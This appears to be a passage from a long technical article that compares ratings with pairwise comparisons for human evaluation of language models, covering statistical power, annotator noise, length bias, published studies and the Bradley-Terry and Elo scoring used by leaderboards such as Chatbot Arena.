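Let Δ be the small difference in true quality between two answers, and let σ_r be the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. If annotators rate both answers, the difference between the two scores has a mean of Δ and a variance of 2σ_r². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives Δ²/(2σ_r²), which measures how much information the two ratings hold about which answer is better.

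Now let σ_c be the noise in each perception when an annotator compares the answers. For a small Δ, Thurstone's formula gives

P(A wins) ≈ 1/2 + Δ/(2σ_c√π).

A single vote between close answers has a variance of 1/4, so its squared signal divided by its variance is Δ²/(πσ_c²). Dividing one result by the other gives

information in one comparison ÷ information in two ratings = (2/π) × (σ_r/σ_c)².

If both methods are equally noisy, a comparison gives 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the two ratings it replaces, so it takes 157 comparisons to match 100 pairs of ratings. For a comparison to be as informative as a pair of ratings, σ_c has to be √(2/π), or 0.80, times σ_r, which means the standard deviation of the noise has to be about 20% lower.

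Removing differences in how strictly annotators rate could produce a cut that large. A 20% lower standard deviation means 36% less variance. If different people rate the two answers and differences in strictness cause more than 36% of the variance, pairwise comparison gets more from the same work for that reason alone. Having the same person rate both answers would also remove those differences, so comparison would then need some other advantage to do better than rating.

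Model A's lead over model B would vary from one prompt to the next even with perfectly consistent annotators, and comparing can't remove that variation. To break even, comparing has to cut the total noise by 20%, so it has to cut the annotators' noise by more. If prompts account for half of the variance in the score differences, the annotators' noise has to fall by about 48%. If they account for more than 64%, direct rating gets more from the same work however consistent the comparisons are.

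The calculation also assumes that annotators can report exactly what they perceive. Real rating scales have a limited number of steps, and coarse scales lose information too. If annotators can only give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, one comparison provides at least as much information as two ratings when both methods are equally noisy.

Graded preferences can recover some of the information a plain vote loses. If annotators reported the size of each gap perfectly, a graded preference between close answers would hold 57% more information than a vote. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for amounts of money, which took little extra time, so a gain that large would be well worth the effort. In practice the gain can be much smaller. In the *Command A* evaluation, which typically used 800 prompts and 65 annotators, the full five-step preference scale ranked the models in the same order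 as counting only wins, ties and losses. The Cohere team kept the extra steps because they made annotators more confident in their answers.

### Counting time as well as noise

Comparisons can still be more efficient than ratings when both are equally noisy, if the comparisons are quick enough. One comparison replaces two ratings, so it is more efficient if it takes less than 64% of the time needed for both. Comparing would have met that threshold in six of Shah and colleagues' seven tasks, even without its lower error rate. The exception was the tagline task, where a comparison took 73% of the time of two ratings.

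How much time comparing saves depends on how much of the work is reading. Someone judging two long answers has to read both with either method, so comparing can only speed up the decision. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated and compared captions, and comparing had no significant time advantage. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. The participants found comparing more natural and less ambiguous, and the researchers suggest that it saves more time when the judgement itself is harder. In the translation experiment by Song and colleagues, comparing took less than half as long as marking errors, but marking errors takes much longer than giving a score.

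Ratings do better relative to comparisons when there are more than two models. A rating of model A helps compare it with every other model, while a vote between A and B helps compare A with C only if other votes connect B to C. Suppose m models are close in quality, both methods are equally noisy, and n judgements are spread evenly. The variance of the estimated gap between any two models is then (m − 1)πσ²/n for comparisons and 2mσ²/n for ratings.

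| Number of models | Comparisons needed to match one rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.54 |

A comparison gives more information than a single rating when there are two models, but it gives less with ten models than with two. It also requires the annotator to read twice as much as a rating does. If a comparison takes as long as two ratings, it has to reduce the noise by about 40% to be the better way to rank ten models.

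### How many ratings a study needs

Researchers can plan a rating study in much the same way as a study of votes. Suppose each of two models receives N ratings with a standard deviation of s, and the true difference between their averages is D. The standard error of the measured difference is s√(2/N), and 80% power requires D to be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 15.7 s²/D² ratings per model.

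Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point takes about 304 ratings per model if the standard deviation is 1.1 points, which is typical of a scale from 1 to 5. Giving both models the same prompts would halve that to 152 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5.

Like the formula for votes, this one assumes independent judgements, but the judgements in rating studies are often far from independent. Card and colleagues surveyed the papers with Likert ratings at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, and found 117 comparisons between a new model and the best older one. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item, usually from three workers. For 34%, the paper did not report how many ratings each item received.

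In the usual design, three workers rate each of 100 items, which gives 300 ratings per model. According to the formula, that should be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a point. Card and colleagues estimated how much workers and items vary from several large datasets, then simulated experiments with that variation. Under the conditions typical of most of the datasets, the usual design had too little power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even in the least noisy data, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

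The formula is too optimistic because a worker can consistently prefer one model. If two of three workers happen to like model A's style, they will favour it throughout, and adding items won't correct the error. Comparisons have the same problem. If three people cast 100 votes each and the correlation between one person's votes is only 0.05, the 300 votes provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. A researcher can usually gain more by recruiting more people than by changing the question they answer.

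Making the question more objective doesn't remove the need for a large sample either. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split human-written summaries of news articles into single facts, and annotators only checked which facts a machine's summary contained. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75. Yet when two systems scored similarly on an automatic measure of word overlap, the power to detect a difference between them was only about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. By the usual formula, reaching 80% would take roughly 1,000 articles. With annotators this consistent, much of the remaining noise probably came from the articles, and comparing the summaries in pairs would not have removed it.

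### Five methods and four chatbots

Smith and colleagues set the methods against each other on the same chatbots. Their main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers had trained it on Reddit posts and then fine-tuned it on conversations. The researchers compared it with three others that they expected to be worse:

- *Length:* the same model without a minimum reply length, so that its replies were often shorter.
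- *Size:* a version with only 90 million parameters.
- *Fine-tuning:* a model of the original size that had learned only from Reddit posts.

Crowdworkers held short conversations in which they and the chatbot each spoke six times. In one method, two chatbots each offered a reply at every turn, and the worker chose which reply to continue with. In another, ACUTE-EVAL, workers chose between two finished conversations. Each chatbot had held these either with people or with itself. In the remaining methods, the worker talked to one chatbot and either marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

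A different method separated the chatbots best for each of the three contrasts, which were reply length, fine-tuning and model size. For reply length, it was comparing whole conversations. Workers asked which chatbot they would prefer to talk to chose the one with longer replies 77% of the time when the chats were between a person and a chatbot, and 82% when they were between chatbots. Choosing reply by reply worked best for fine-tuning, where the main chatbot won more turns in 93% of conversations, but against the smaller model it did so in only 49%. Final ratings worked best for model size, with the larger model averaging 4.19 and the smaller one 3.97.

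The table gives the number of judgements needed for 80% power, assuming that the leads Smith and colleagues measured are exact and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 they reported. It lists comparisons of whole conversations with people first, then ratings per model. The two numbers are directly comparable because one comparison covers two conversations, as does one rating of each model.

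| Contrast | Preferred partner | More human | More interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27 / 657 | 27 / 261 | 16 / 90 |
| Size | 545 / 392 | 162 / 63 | 242 / 125 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 / 24 | 1,226 / 19 | 242 / 22 |

Comparisons needed far fewer judgements than ratings to detect the difference in length, but ratings needed fewer for the other two contrasts, whichever question workers answered. Smith and colleagues think longer replies stand out when two conversations are side by side. Workers may be noticing a real improvement or just rewarding length.

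For fine-tuning, the workers' role differed along with the method. Workers who gave ratings had talked to the chatbot themselves, while those who compared whole conversations had only read them. The researchers suspect that readers skim past nonsensical replies that someone taking part would notice. Reply-by-reply choices also did well, which supports this explanation, since the workers making them were taking part too. So ratings may have done well on this contrast because the raters had been in the conversations.

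The size results are the least certain. Smith and colleagues had only about 68 ratings per model, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.19 points. The lead of 0.22 in preference is only slightly more than one standard error, and the lead of 0.17 for length is slightly less than one. The 392 and 657 in the table could therefore be far too high or far too low. The rating leads for fine-tuning, between 0.89 and 0.99, are about five standard errors.

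Smith and colleagues also estimated the hours of work needed for a significant result, including the time to train new workers. These estimates roughly followed the win rates, so no method was always fastest. The estimates also depend on how researchers count the time spent producing conversations. Comparing two finished conversations took about 67 seconds of paid work. Rating a conversation took almost four minutes, because the worker had to hold the conversation, mark every reply and answer three questions at the end. At those rates, detecting the difference in size would take about 10 hours of comparing or 50 hours of rating, although the 50 hours would also answer the other two questions.

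Most of that saving comes from reusing conversations. If researchers save 24 conversations from each chatbot, they can make 576 pairs, enough for all 545 comparisons. New conversations for every comparison could add up to 70 hours. But 24 conversations are a small sample of what a chatbot can do, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, and hundreds of votes on them may show only that one chatbot's saved conversations were better.

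Ratings also varied by day, perhaps because different people were working. The researchers had to collect ratings for all four chatbots at the same time to keep the scores comparable, but they could spread comparisons over several weeks. When they split the work into 45-minute blocks, the win rate from the chatbots' chats with themselves typically varied by 6 to 9 percentage points between blocks, while the win rate calculated from final ratings varied by 14 to 16.

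Mixing the two methods was a reasonable compromise. With one reply-by-reply choice for every five comparisons of whole conversations, the main chatbot's win rate on preference was 80% when the chatbots differed in length, 54% when they differed in size and 69% when they differed in fine-tuning. The mixture kept most of the sensitivity to length but gained only a little of the reply-by-reply method's sensitivity to fine-tuning.

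All four chatbots are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models from 2025 or 2026. Today's leading chatbots rarely give the senseless replies that made the fine-tuning contrast easy to detect. Differences between them may be more like the size contrast, which was hard to detect with any method, and may appear only in conversations much longer than six turns.

### The same experts, rating and comparing

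The closest recent experiment used paintings instead of text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. The specialists scored every work from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and two days later compared pairs of the same works on the same qualities.

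The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. The researchers also turned the ratings into votes on the same pairs, as Shah and colleagues had done. All five experts agreed on 42% of the pairs when they voted directly, but on only 29% when the votes came from ratings. However, the experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

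The comparisons produced more agreement but took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took about 7. Each comparison took about 42 seconds, only a little longer than the 34 seconds for each rating. But each expert compared 612 pairs and rated only 50 paintings, so the comparison results were based on more than ten times as many judgements.

More raters would have been a cheaper way to get the same consistency. If r is the correlation between two experts' rankings, the usual formula for the reliability of an average over k experts is

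kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For five experts who compare, this gives 0.93. Nine experts who rate would reach the same figure in a little over 4 hours per type of painting, while the five who compared took about 36 hours. Comparing so many pairs removes most of the noise in each expert's ranking, but experts also differ in taste, and only adding more experts reduces the effect of those differences.

Zhao and colleagues probably collected more comparisons than they needed. When they used an AI model's votes to test smaller numbers of pairs, the ranking settled well before 612 pairs. But even a quarter of the pairs would have taken the experts about 9 hours per type, twice as long as the nine sets of ratings. This result applies to ranking 50 items at once. For someone choosing between two paintings, the time per judgement matters more, and comparison did well on that measure.

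### When one judge has favourites

If a rater consistently favours certain models, using more prompts won't remove the resulting error. Pairwise comparison may reduce it if the favouritism comes partly from how the rater uses the rating scale. The best evidence on this comes from AI judges, which can score thousands of answers and for which human fatigue isn't a factor.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements by nine AI judges. He separated the real differences between systems, with variance σ_s², from each judge's lasting preferences for particular systems, with variance σ_sj². With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, the reliability of the scores can rise only to

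σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

A common minimum for reliability is 0.8. When the judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, reliability could reach at most 0.60 across all nine judges and just under 0.80 across the six newest. With pairwise comparisons, the limit rose to 0.986, so a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Canceling this out means judging every pair in both orders, which doubles the work. The extra work matters less when the judge is a program than when it is a paid annotator.

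Better rating instructions also helped. On the same prompts, replacing a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers cut the number of AI judges needed from 18 to 3. Some of the apparent weakness of ratings may therefore come from the scale.

Other AI judges have shown no clear advantage for comparing. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested models that judged replies to hateful posts, and found no significant difference in agreement between their direct comparisons and comparisons made from their scores. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, so all the pairs made from their scores were ties. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did vary its scores, agreed significantly better on coherence when it rated replies than when it compared them (kappa 0.35 against 0.25). No test has yet shown whether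 comparing would reduce favouritism in people as much as it did in Anand's AI judges.

### Splitting the budget

Since the better method depends on how far apart the models are, a study can use ratings to find the best few models and then comparisons to separate them. Suppose a developer wants the best of ten models. With 100 ratings each and a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 0.16 points, so the developer can safely drop any model that trails the leader by half a point. If three remain, detecting a 55% win rate in each of their three pairs takes about 2,360 comparisons, instead of 35,300 for all 45 pairs. A few early comparisons could also have eliminated the weakest models, so the ratings don't account for all of this reduction.

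*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for deciding, after each judgement, whether to ask for a thumbs-up rating or a comparison next. The method accounts for possible differences in cost and accuracy between the two. Early comparisons are often wasteful because learning which of the two worst candidates is better does little to identify the best. In simulations, the method selected better candidates than the few existing alternatives.

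They also describe their initial mistake of using a program that rewards any reduction in uncertainty. Such a program selects too many ratings because ratings, unlike comparisons, measure how good the candidates are on average, and that average has no effect on which candidate is best.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons and ratings by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of borderline quality. In simulations with a fixed budget, using both gave more accurate scores than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program could choose which of them to compare.

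*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for switching to comparisons late in a study. Even without noise, ratings on a discrete scale can't separate two similar items unless some raters place them on different steps. A roughly correct order of n items takes a number of ratings proportional to n log n, but each additional rater then reveals less, and a precise order takes many more ratings than comparisons.

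## Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing

A study can use ratings to narrow ten models down to three and then comparisons to choose among the three, but this works only if raters and comparers value the same things. The break-even calculations rest on the same assumption, that a score and a vote are both noisy measurements of one underlying quality. If the two methods measure different qualities, collecting more judgements won't resolve disagreements between them.

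Disagreement between the methods isn't proof of this, because noisy readings of the same quality also disagree. Psychologists have a standard correction for noise. Let r_RC be the correlation between ratings and scores from comparisons, r_RR the correlation between two separate rounds of rating, and r_CC the correlation between two rounds of comparing. Without noise, the correlation between the methods would be about

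r_RC / √(r_RR × r_CC).

Suppose ratings and comparisons have a correlation of 0.6. If each method has a correlation of only 0.64 with its own repeat, the correlation between the methods is 0.94 after correcting for noise, and they measure nearly the same thing. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with its repeat, the corrected correlation is 0.67, and they differ considerably. A fair test therefore has to repeat each method, which few studies do.

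### Five hundred pairs, judged both ways

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small, now obsolete model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers pooled three of the four judgements. They then converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one.

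| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict from both methods | 40.6% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The methods therefore disagreed on about 59% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI model GPT-3.5, but its tables have these the other way round.)

The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Ties were especially likely in the ratings because about 80% of scores were above 4. The researchers also say they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number when measuring agreement. If they did the same here, averages of 5.0 and 5.33 became a tie. People who all use the same method also disagree mostly about ties, as the annotators in *Diffusion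 Large Language Models as Judges* did.

The two methods agreed only a little more often than chance. Unrelated judgements would have matched on 33% of pairs, given how often each method produced each verdict. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Switching between ratings and comparisons seems to have changed the judgments no more than switching evaluators did. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time by the same rule.

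That conclusion is slightly too generous, because the 63.1% compares two panels of three, and panels are less noisy than individuals. If nobody called a tie and each person picked the better answer 70% of the time, one person would match a panel of three on 61% of pairs, and two such panels would match each other on 66%. So if the two methods measured the same thing, they should have agreed a few points more often than 62.7%. With 500 pairs, a shortfall that small could easily be due to chance.

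The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* sets a higher standard, because the same people compared the same pairs twice, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. In the Alpaca study, when the comparison named a winner, the ratings favoured the same answer only 40% of the time. This gap is too large to be chance, but the studies differed in more than method. In the Alpaca study, different people did the rating and the comparing, and the pairs came from a single weak model. In the repeat test, an AI model had screened the pairs for substantial differences.

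Other results from the Alpaca study fit more than one explanation. The gap between the two answers' scores was larger where the methods agreed, and the comparers were more divided where the methods disagreed. Noise would produce both patterns, since it most easily reverses small differences. Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that when two answers are close, people decide by the quality they care about most, and that this quality can change with the method. But the annotators' explanations don't show a consistent change. According to the abstract, raters favoured dense answers and comparers favoured accurate ones, but in an example later in the paper, comparers liked an answer for its density and raters marked it down for the same reason.

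Bansal and colleagues also asked people to score both answers side by side. On 58% of pairs, the verdict from these scores differed from the verdict from the separate scores. The researchers take this as evidence that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Noise in the separate scores would produce the same result, and a second round of separate scoring would have shown how noisy they were.

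A newer dataset, from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), makes that check possible. It contains 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 12,500 preferences between pairs of answers. An analyst could split the raters into two groups and test whether the preferences agree with the ratings less than the two groups agree with each other.

### An advantage that vanished under ratings

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether choosing ratings or comparisons changes which system looks better. They had GPT-3.5 judge thousands of Alpaca's answers by both methods, then trained one reward model on its ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers kept each reward model's top-scoring answer to each prompt. People then judged these answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

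An ordinary Alpaca answer won 33.9% of comparisons against DaVinci-003, counting ties as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on choices produced twice the gain of training on scores when people compared answers, but slightly less when people rated them. Coarse ratings probably don't explain this reversal, because the extra ties they create would have shrunk both gains, and only the gain from training on choices shrank much.

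This change may be due to chance, however. Training on choices led by 5.9 points under comparison and trailed by 0.7 under rating. By a rough calculation, that 6.6-point swing is a little less than two standard errors. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but the reward models had been trained on GPT-3.5's judgements. If the effect is real, a developer who both trains and tests a model with comparisons could report progress that people who see one answer at a time would hardly notice.

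### Whether the methods rank models alike

Disagreements over single answers matter less if they average out across a model's answers. Popp, Keck and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, using four models that are now old. Each model answered a question about a short text from the internal website of the researchers' institute, and the researchers picked one of its best answers and one of its worst. Twenty people, five for each method, judged these eight texts on qualities such as correctness and fluency. The researchers also collected written and spoken comments, which they count as two further methods.

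| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (wins) | GPT-4 (333) | Luminous (249) | Llama 2 (226) | Mistral (215) |
| Rating from 1 to 5 (average) | GPT-4 (3.94) | Llama 2 (2.89) | Luminous (2.81) | Mistral (2.72) |
| Yes-or-no questions (yes answers) | GPT-4 (77) | Llama 2 (53) | Luminous (51) | Mistral (46) |
| Best–worst scaling (best minus worst) | GPT-4 (44) | Mistral (−6) | Llama 2 (−15) | Luminous (−23) |

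GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order of the other three models varied. The paper's text places Mistral last under every method, but Mistral is second in the paper's best–worst scores. With five people per method and small gaps between the averages, these differences in order could be noise.

Another possible explanation for the models changing places is that the two methods spaced the texts differently. Ratings and comparisons put all eight texts in the same order, except for the two worst, which were nonsense. But Luminous's best text won 27 more comparisons than Llama 2's best, while its average rating was only 0.04 points higher. That small lead couldn't make up for Luminous's worst text, which was rated 0.2 points lower than Llama 2's worst.

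In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgement on a much larger scale, for 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers compared answers to 20 prompts per language and also scored each answer from 0 to 5. An answer could earn up to two points for its language, up to two for how well it did the task, and one for containing no invented facts. Three people made each judgement.

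The two methods gave similar but not identical rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged about 0.74, so the methods disagreed about the order of roughly 13% of model pairs. Agreement was lowest in Hindi (0.62) and highest in Odia (0.89). Tau averaged 0.76 between rankings from people's comparisons and rankings from GPT-4's, so changing the method altered the ranking about as much as replacing people with GPT-4.

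The largest mismatch was in Hindi, where GPT-3.5 came fifth of 20 models by score and 17th by comparison. Its average score was 4.50, while Navarasa, a model tuned for Indian languages, averaged 3.80, but the comparisons imply that Navarasa would beat GPT-3.5 about 80% of the time. Watts and colleagues noticed that people tended to prefer friendly, well-formatted answers that used everyday language and examples. These qualities counted for little in the scoring criteria, so a plain, correct answer could earn nearly full marks and still lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's two ranks were never more than three places apart in the other nine languages.

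The comparisons were consistent, with more than 90% of verdicts unchanged when the researchers repeated pairs in the opposite order. The scores came from only 20 answers per model in each language, so they may be noisy. Comparers decided which answer was better overall, while scorers applied three fixed criteria. This difference may explain some of the mismatch, and a single overall score might have matched the comparisons better.

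### What people notice when they see two answers

Seeing two answers together draws attention to their differences. This can expose a mistake, such as the friendly bread answer's claim about dry air, but it also draws attention to length, layout and tone, which a reader can notice before checking any facts. Most of the annotators who gave Watts and colleagues feedback found comparing easier because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. They had to search online to score answers for invented facts. In the study by Popp and colleagues, three of the five people who compared texts found the work tedious, and some began to skim.

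Ratings and comparisons differ most clearly on reply length. When Smith and colleagues tested it, the chatbot with longer replies won 77% of whole-conversation comparisons but led by only 0.17 points on a 1-to-5 rating scale.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain how a 0.17-point lead in ratings could go with a 77% win rate in comparisons. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1 points and both methods measured the same quality with equal noise, a 0.17-point lead would correspond to a win rate of about 54%. The rating study was small, so the true lead could have been as high as about 0.54 points, but the win rate would still be only 64%. For a 0.54-point lead to produce a 77% win rate, comparisons would have to be less than half as noisy as ratings.

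One interpretation is that people really prefer fuller replies and that ratings don't capture this. A short reply can seem perfectly good until the reader sees what a longer one adds, and a five-step scale leaves little room to record the difference. The ratings offer some support, since people also rated the chatbot with longer replies nearly half a point more interesting.

The other interpretation is that comparing creates a bias. Length is the easiest difference to spot, so someone with two long conversations to read may use it as a shortcut. Chatbot users normally see one reply at a time, so a difference that stands out only side by side may not matter to them. Some public rankings adjust for length statistically. This makes sense if the preference is a bias, but if the preference is real, the adjustment removes something users value.

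Longer answers don't always win. In the Alpaca study, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and scores did not rise with length. The answers were all short, though, so length could have had little effect. In the study by Popp and colleagues, a two-sentence text from Luminous won more comparisons than either of GPT-4's longer ones, but avoiding repetition was one of the qualities people judged. Watts and colleagues found a slight preference for longer answers, which grew with the difference in length until it passed 100 words, then weakened. They suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

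To separate a real preference from a bias, researchers can change an answer's length and see whether people's choices change too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to each task at three levels of quality. The lawyers compared answers on some tasks and, on others, scored them against a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts.

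Comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time and scores 54.2%, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer took 4.7. But the answers meant to be better were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answer in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to compare the new pairs. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the amount by which the better answers' win rate exceeded 50%.

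If that share applied to all the comparisons, the better answer would win only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the 54.2% from scores. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Under that assumption, the better answer lost more often than it won when it was shorter, because length accounted for more than half of the advantage.

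Yang and colleagues don't call this preference for longer answers a bias, because good legal work often needs room for exceptions and detail. Rewriting a weak answer to make it longer may also have improved it. The lawyers compared the rewritten pairs but didn't score them, so the study can't show whether length would also have affected their scores. Longer answers could easily earn more points on a list of criteria by covering more of them.

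A cleaner test would use two longer versions of the same answer, one with useful detail and one with padding. If people preferred the padded version to the original when they saw the two together, but rated it no higher when they saw it alone, the comparison would be creating a bias. If only the detailed version beat the original, and it was rated no higher alone, the comparison would be revealing a real preference. Researchers could also give each user one version and measure how well it helps them finish a task, which would show whether the answers that win comparisons are more useful.

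## How comparisons are combined into one ranking

Counting wins doesn't rank models fairly when they face different opponents. Suppose model X wins 45% of its votes against the strongest models on a site, while model Y wins 70% against some of the weakest. Y has the higher win rate, but X may be the better model. Chatbot Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Those models can't all face the same opponents, because a 2023 model that the site has since retired can't be compared directly with one released in late 2026.

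### One score per model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model i a score s_i and assumes that

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j,

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Equal scores mean a 50% win rate. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, and the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by choosing the average.

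The best scores are the ones that make the actual votes most probable. If w_ij is the number of votes that i won against j, the probability of all the votes together, called the likelihood, is

L = ∏ P(i beats j)^(w_ij),

with one factor for each model's wins over each opponent. Standard software can maximise the logarithm of L as a logistic regression. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, describe the table this takes for their site, where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific papers. Each vote is a row, with 1 in the column of the first model, −1 in the column of the second and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first model won.

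With the best-fitting scores, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as it actually had. X therefore gets a high score for winning 45% of its comparisons against strong models, while Y gets only a modest score for winning 70% against weak ones.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and nobody compares A with C. The odds in each contest are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so each gap in score is ln 1.5 = 0.405. The gap between A and C is then 0.811, which gives A odds of 2.25 and a win rate of 69% against C.

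If A and C do meet and A wins only 60 of 100 votes, no set of scores can match all three results. The best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%. A's predicted total is still 120 wins out of 200, as observed.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models fit the same likelihood but score a single answer to a prompt.

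### From scores to points

Public rankings usually multiply the scores by about 174, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The convention comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, notes that the rescaling doesn't change the fitted probabilities or the order of the models. A gap of 35 points corresponds to a 55% win rate, 70 points to 60% and 100 points to 64%. If X's opponents all score 1,500 and Y's all score 1,300, X's score is 1,465 and Y's is 1,447, so X is ahead by 18 points despite its lower win rate.

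For a single pair with n decisive votes and a win rate of p, the standard error of the gap is

174 / √(n p(1 − p)) points.

With 60 wins in 100, the standard error is about 35 points, so the 95% interval around the 70-point gap runs from roughly 0 to 140. The predicted gap between A and C includes the error from both contests and is 141 points ±98, so A's win rate against C could be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

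For two nearly equal models compared only with each other, the interval is about ±681/√n points, so an interval of ±10 takes about 4,640 decisive votes. The intervals that Arena listed for single models in November 2026 were close to the values this formula gives.

| Votes for the model | Interval from the formula | Interval on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 819 | ±24 | ±21 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
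| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |

The match is approximate because the site's votes include ties and its models face many opponents of different strengths. The gap between two models' scores is also less certain than either score. If the errors are independent and each score has a margin of error of ±10, the gap has a margin of about ±14.

### What votes against other models add

Two models on Chatbot Arena may never have been compared directly, but votes against shared opponents can still be used to estimate the gap between them. Suppose A and C are both close in quality to B, and each has been compared with B in n votes. The estimated gap between A and C then has twice the variance it would have with n direct votes, so the 2n indirect votes give only as much precision as n/2 direct ones, a quarter as many.

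If A and C each have 100 votes against each of the same 50 opponents, those 10,000 votes measure the gap between A and C as precisely as 2,500 direct votes would. This is inefficient for someone who cares only about A and C, but the votes also help to place the 50 opponents. Votes against retired models likewise help to place the models that remain, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the fit includes those votes even though the retired models no longer appear in the ranking.

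*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) explains that indirect votes can place all models in one ranking only if a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. If voters had compared the models of 2025 only with one another, and likewise those of 2026, an analyst could raise every 2026 model's score by 200 points and fit the votes equally well. Comparing a single pair, with one model from each group, would solve the problem in principle, but every comparison across the groups would then depend on the votes for that pair.

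Shah and colleagues worked out how the choice of pairs affects the total squared error in the estimated scores of d items after n comparisons. The error grows in proportion to d²/n, the best possible rate, if people compare every pair or compare each item with one common reference. A sparse network also reaches this rate if it has no bottlenecks. With a chain, a ring or two groups joined by one pair, the error can grow at least as fast as d³/n.

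With ten equally good models and 4,500 votes, the precision of the estimated gap between two models depends on which pairs people compare. If the votes cover all 45 pairs evenly, the gap between any two models has a margin of error of about ±30 points. If every vote compares a model with one reference, the margin for the gap between two of the other models is about ±43. If people compare each model only with its neighbours in a chain, the margin is still ±30 between neighbours but rises to ±91 between the two ends, because the errors in the nine gaps along the chain accumulate.

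All indirect evidence relies on the assumption that one score per model is enough. For two closely related models, Bakshi and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 260 direct votes give the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes are collected.

### Updating after every vote

Chess organisers don't refit all their scores after each game. In the original Elo system, the winner takes points from the loser. A player's rating R becomes

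R + K(S − E),

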